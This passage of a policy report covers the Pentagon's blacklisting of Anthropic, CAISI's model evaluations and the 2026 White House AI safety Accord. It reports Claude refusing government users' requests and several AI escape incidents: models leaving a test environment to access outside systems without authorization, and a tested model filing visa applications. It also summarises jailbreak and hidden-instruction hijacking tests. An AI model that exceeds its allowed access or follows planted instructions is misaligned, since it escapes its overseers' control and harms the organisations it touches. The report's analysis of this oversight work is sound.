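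The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected outright only the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also cleared some agencies that had not made a final decision. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude.

#### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. The D.C. Circuit found that these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked more than once. Those incidents and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down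 and causing operations to fail.

On free speech, the majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a term he considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation. On process, section 4713 lets an agency act before giving notice when national security requires urgent action. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the conclusion that "the President and the Secretary of War" must decide how to balance the competing risks.

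Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

#### Why the outcomes differ

Part of the difference comes from the statutes. A company that openly builds limits into its product is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system. Describing it as a person who "manipulates" how a product functions is easier, though still a stretch. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

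The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a ban covering agencies with no role in national security and a boycott that the government would not defend. Both look like punishment. The exclusion under section 4713 looks more like a purchasing decision because it is limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain.

But the two courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted, a question both had to decide, and the record supports either answer. He had demanded the term for months before the dispute became public, which favors the D.C. Circuit's reading, but his stated reasons included many complaints about the company's attitude, as Lin's reading would suggest. Lin's account of the model's refusals is more detailed. In the one incident she describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency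 to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about how the military version would behave in combat.

### Where the case stands

Both rulings are in force. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again, and defense contractors may use it in their private business. The Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for the department. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. The court said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Fox News.

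On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts deny most rehearing requests. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too.

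A victory might come too late for Anthropic to regain the business. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers. MeriTalk gives September 29 as the deadline for removing the rest. Yet parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model.

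### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that elected officials are accountable for military decisions in a way a company is not. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance or weapon, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this point in April, saying that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and not to a technology company. On this view, if lawful uses are too dangerous, the remedy is a better law that binds every supplier.

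Another argument is practical and does not depend on Anthropic's motives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will work and that the contract allows the use. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are imprecise, and a lawyer may have to interpret them during a crisis. The problem grows with five suppliers and five different policies.

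On the other side, a supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify a plane for a maneuver that might break its wings without defying elected government. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on similar grounds. Its objection to mass surveillance was closer to a moral and political judgment, so the comparison is weaker there. But a company does not need expert knowledge to decline a sale. The Pentagon had accepted both limits for two years, had other vendors to choose from, and had an offer of help with the transition.

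Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But they disagree about what the government may do to a company that has declined. The worry about reliability is a reason to drop Claude from Pentagon systems, and even from subcontractors' work on those systems, but not to forbid a boot supplier to use it or to remove it from the Treasury. Forcing Anthropic to supply the model under the Defense Production Act would have taken away the company's option to decline.

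The measures could also deter other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said that professional debate about AI's dangers would suffer. After the September decision, the trade group CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

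That uncertainty extends to safety training. The majority counted restrictions trained into Claude as evidence of risk, and all leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. The GSA's 2026 clause could require a developer to warn one agency that its guardrails have weakened, while another agency treats strong guardrails as a threat to national security. The risk is probably small for a company that has accepted "any lawful use", since the majority also relied on the contract dispute. It still gives developers a reason to build a separate military model with fewer refusals, and the public would know little about its testing.

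## Government safety testing outside purchasing rules, 2024 to 2026

The federal government kept testing frontier models after OMB dropped red-teaming records from its purchasing rules in April 2025. A testing body in the Department of Commerce tested them under voluntary agreements with developers, and agencies did not have to consider its results when they bought a model. In September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls. That promise has no stated effect on their federal contracts.

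### The AI Safety Institute's agreements and tests

The Department of Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding. A month later, in M-24-18, OMB let agencies accept the institute's test records as part of a vendor's documentation.

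The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on October 22, 2024. They published a summary four weeks after the release. The table shows some of the scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
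|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |

Some of these differences are tiny. In the first row, the gap is a single challenge out of 40.

On biology questions, the model did about as well as its competitors and usually much worse than human experts, though it sometimes beat the experts when it had access to specialist software. The testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and most worked. That finding might have been useful to a buyer before signing a contract. Anthropic was free to release the model whatever the institutes found.

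The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, giving it ten attempts at each of the same 40 cybersecurity challenges (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It solved 45 percent at least once, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. By the formula in their technical report, the standard error on such a score is about 8 percentage points, so the result suggests that o1 was better but is not conclusive. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency also read the transcripts to judge how realistic the tasks were.

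US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that did not have all the safeguards of the public version. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release", or as an endorsement of its suitability for any task.

### The change to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI would also study foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and serve as the industry's main government contact for testing.

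According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd criticism of the institute, which had only voluntary agreements and could not limit anyone. It better fits the reporting duties in Biden's executive order, which Trump had already revoked.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Later events give some support to both views. CAISI continued to test American models for dangerous capabilities, but its best-known public reports have been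 about Chinese models.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to advance the science of AI evaluation and publish guidelines to help agencies run their own tests. It also wanted the government to assess foreign models.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

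The result most relevant to a buyer concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This ratio doesn't show how often attacks succeed. If attacks on the American models succeeded 1 percent of the time, the rate for DeepSeek's would be 12 percent, but at 5 percent it would be 60.

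CAISI also found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists cost and adoption alongside security. Cost and adoption have more to do with trade competition than with safety, and CAISI's parent department also promotes American industry. However, outsiders can check much of the work because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

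For the same reason, CAISI doesn't need DeepSeek's permission to run tests. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 on rented chips, first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. NIST concluded that the best American models were roughly eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

Testing a model only in English can miss most of its political slant. In another evaluation, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, politically sensitive questions in Chinese and English. According to NIST, its answers matched about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

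### More access to American models

In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

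Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers find out what a model can do if someone gets past its filters. Testers can also work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

The agreement with xAI came almost ten months after the Pentagon's award to the company and more than seven months after the GSA arranged to sell Grok to civilian agencies. CAISI may have tested Grok informally before then, but neither the Pentagon nor the GSA is known to have required such a test as a condition of its deal.

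On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up another voluntary process. Developers can give national security agencies early access for up to 30 days (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026) to their models with the strongest cyberattack capabilities. The government cannot approve or block a release. The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in a coalition letter that September, ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

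### CAISI's agreement with the GSA

CAISI's clearest connection to federal purchasing is its March 2026 agreement with GSA. The agreement is meant to improve testing on USAi, the platform where agencies can try out models. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

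When announcing the agreement, neither agency said that a model must take or pass a CAISI test before joining USAi or winning a contract. The planned work covers "performance, security, and functionality" in everyday use, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). A checklist for everyday use may help an agency find a chatbot that summarizes accurately, but it might not include a test for weapons knowledge.

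CAISI's announced agreements with developers don't mention purchasing either. NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Officials from agencies that buy AI may learn about a model's weaknesses by taking part in an evaluation, but it is not public whether they are allowed to use that knowledge when choosing a vendor.

CAISI's work can still influence purchases indirectly if officials choose to use it. An agency can cite the DeepSeek report when it rejects a product built on DeepSeek's models, or use CAISI's methods when it exercises the testing right in the GSA's standard clause.

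### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the Accord is about today's frontier models as well as future ones. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

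Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to establish:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
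3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls; and
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to four cases Anthropic had reported, in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and to similar problems OpenAI and Meta had disclosed.

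Another incident led to the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OMB had dropped its own incident-reporting term for AI vendors a year and a half earlier.

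The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on the following dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
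| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The board meeting is the weakest of the five commitments, because the White House said the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as designed.

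### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The Accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Published accounts of the Accord and its deadlines do not mention purchasing or any effect on the federal contracts of a company that breaks it.

Signing it did not bring a company contracts either. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems, and it remained excluded.

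An agency could change this by writing one of the promises into a contract, for example by requiring a vendor to hand over its auditor's report. Because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force, officials could also apply pressure informally, though such pressure is unpredictable.

### Contract terms compared with voluntary commitments

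| | Testing as a term of sale | Testing by voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any vendor that wants the contract, but only for products the government buys | Only companies that agree, but including models they have not released or sold |
| Enforceability | Agency can withhold payment, terminate or decline to renew | No stated penalty |
| Disclosure | Vendor gives records to the agency; M-24-18 also called for publication where feasible | CAISI publishes some results; auditors under the Accord report to the company's board |
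| Speed | Months to draft, and then usually only new or renewed contracts | Can begin at once, and before a model's release |

Neither the CAISI agreements nor the Accord covers the whole industry. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the companies in CAISI's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. A contract term would apply to any of the three that sold the relevant product to an agency. It would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, and several of the incidents that led to the Accord occurred during internal use.

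The voluntary route has been faster than purchasing rules. The GSA took about nine months to move its contract clause from first draft to mandatory use, and many older contracts still don't contain it. The Accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing. Speed is useful when developers release new models every few months, but the companies could agree so quickly partly because little of what they promised was enforceable.

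Voluntary testing can also reveal more about a model. Suppose a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 60 of 200 attempts without its filters and in 3 of 200 with them. By testing the unfiltered version, CAISI would learn how much the model's safety depends on the filters. An agency testing the product it had bought would see only the 3 in 200. Developers may be more willing to provide the unfiltered version to CAISI because a bad result cannot lose them a sale. CAISI also has specialists whom most purchasing offices lack.

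But the agency in this example could refuse to buy the model or insist on better filters, while CAISI could only recommend them. The agency might never hear of CAISI's result. Vendors that had signed contracts with M-24-18's terms also remained bound by them after OMB rescinded the memo, whereas CAISI renegotiated its agreements to suit the new administration. And a contract can bind a company that would never have volunteered for testing, which matters most for careless developers because they have the least reason to invite testers in.

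The government could link safety testing to purchasing by requiring vendors of the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation and give the buyer a summary. If the evaluation had no passing score, developers would have less reason to hide a model's weaknesses, though they could still lose a sale because of the summary. CAISI would also need enough staff to evaluate each new product and every major new version. It had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements.
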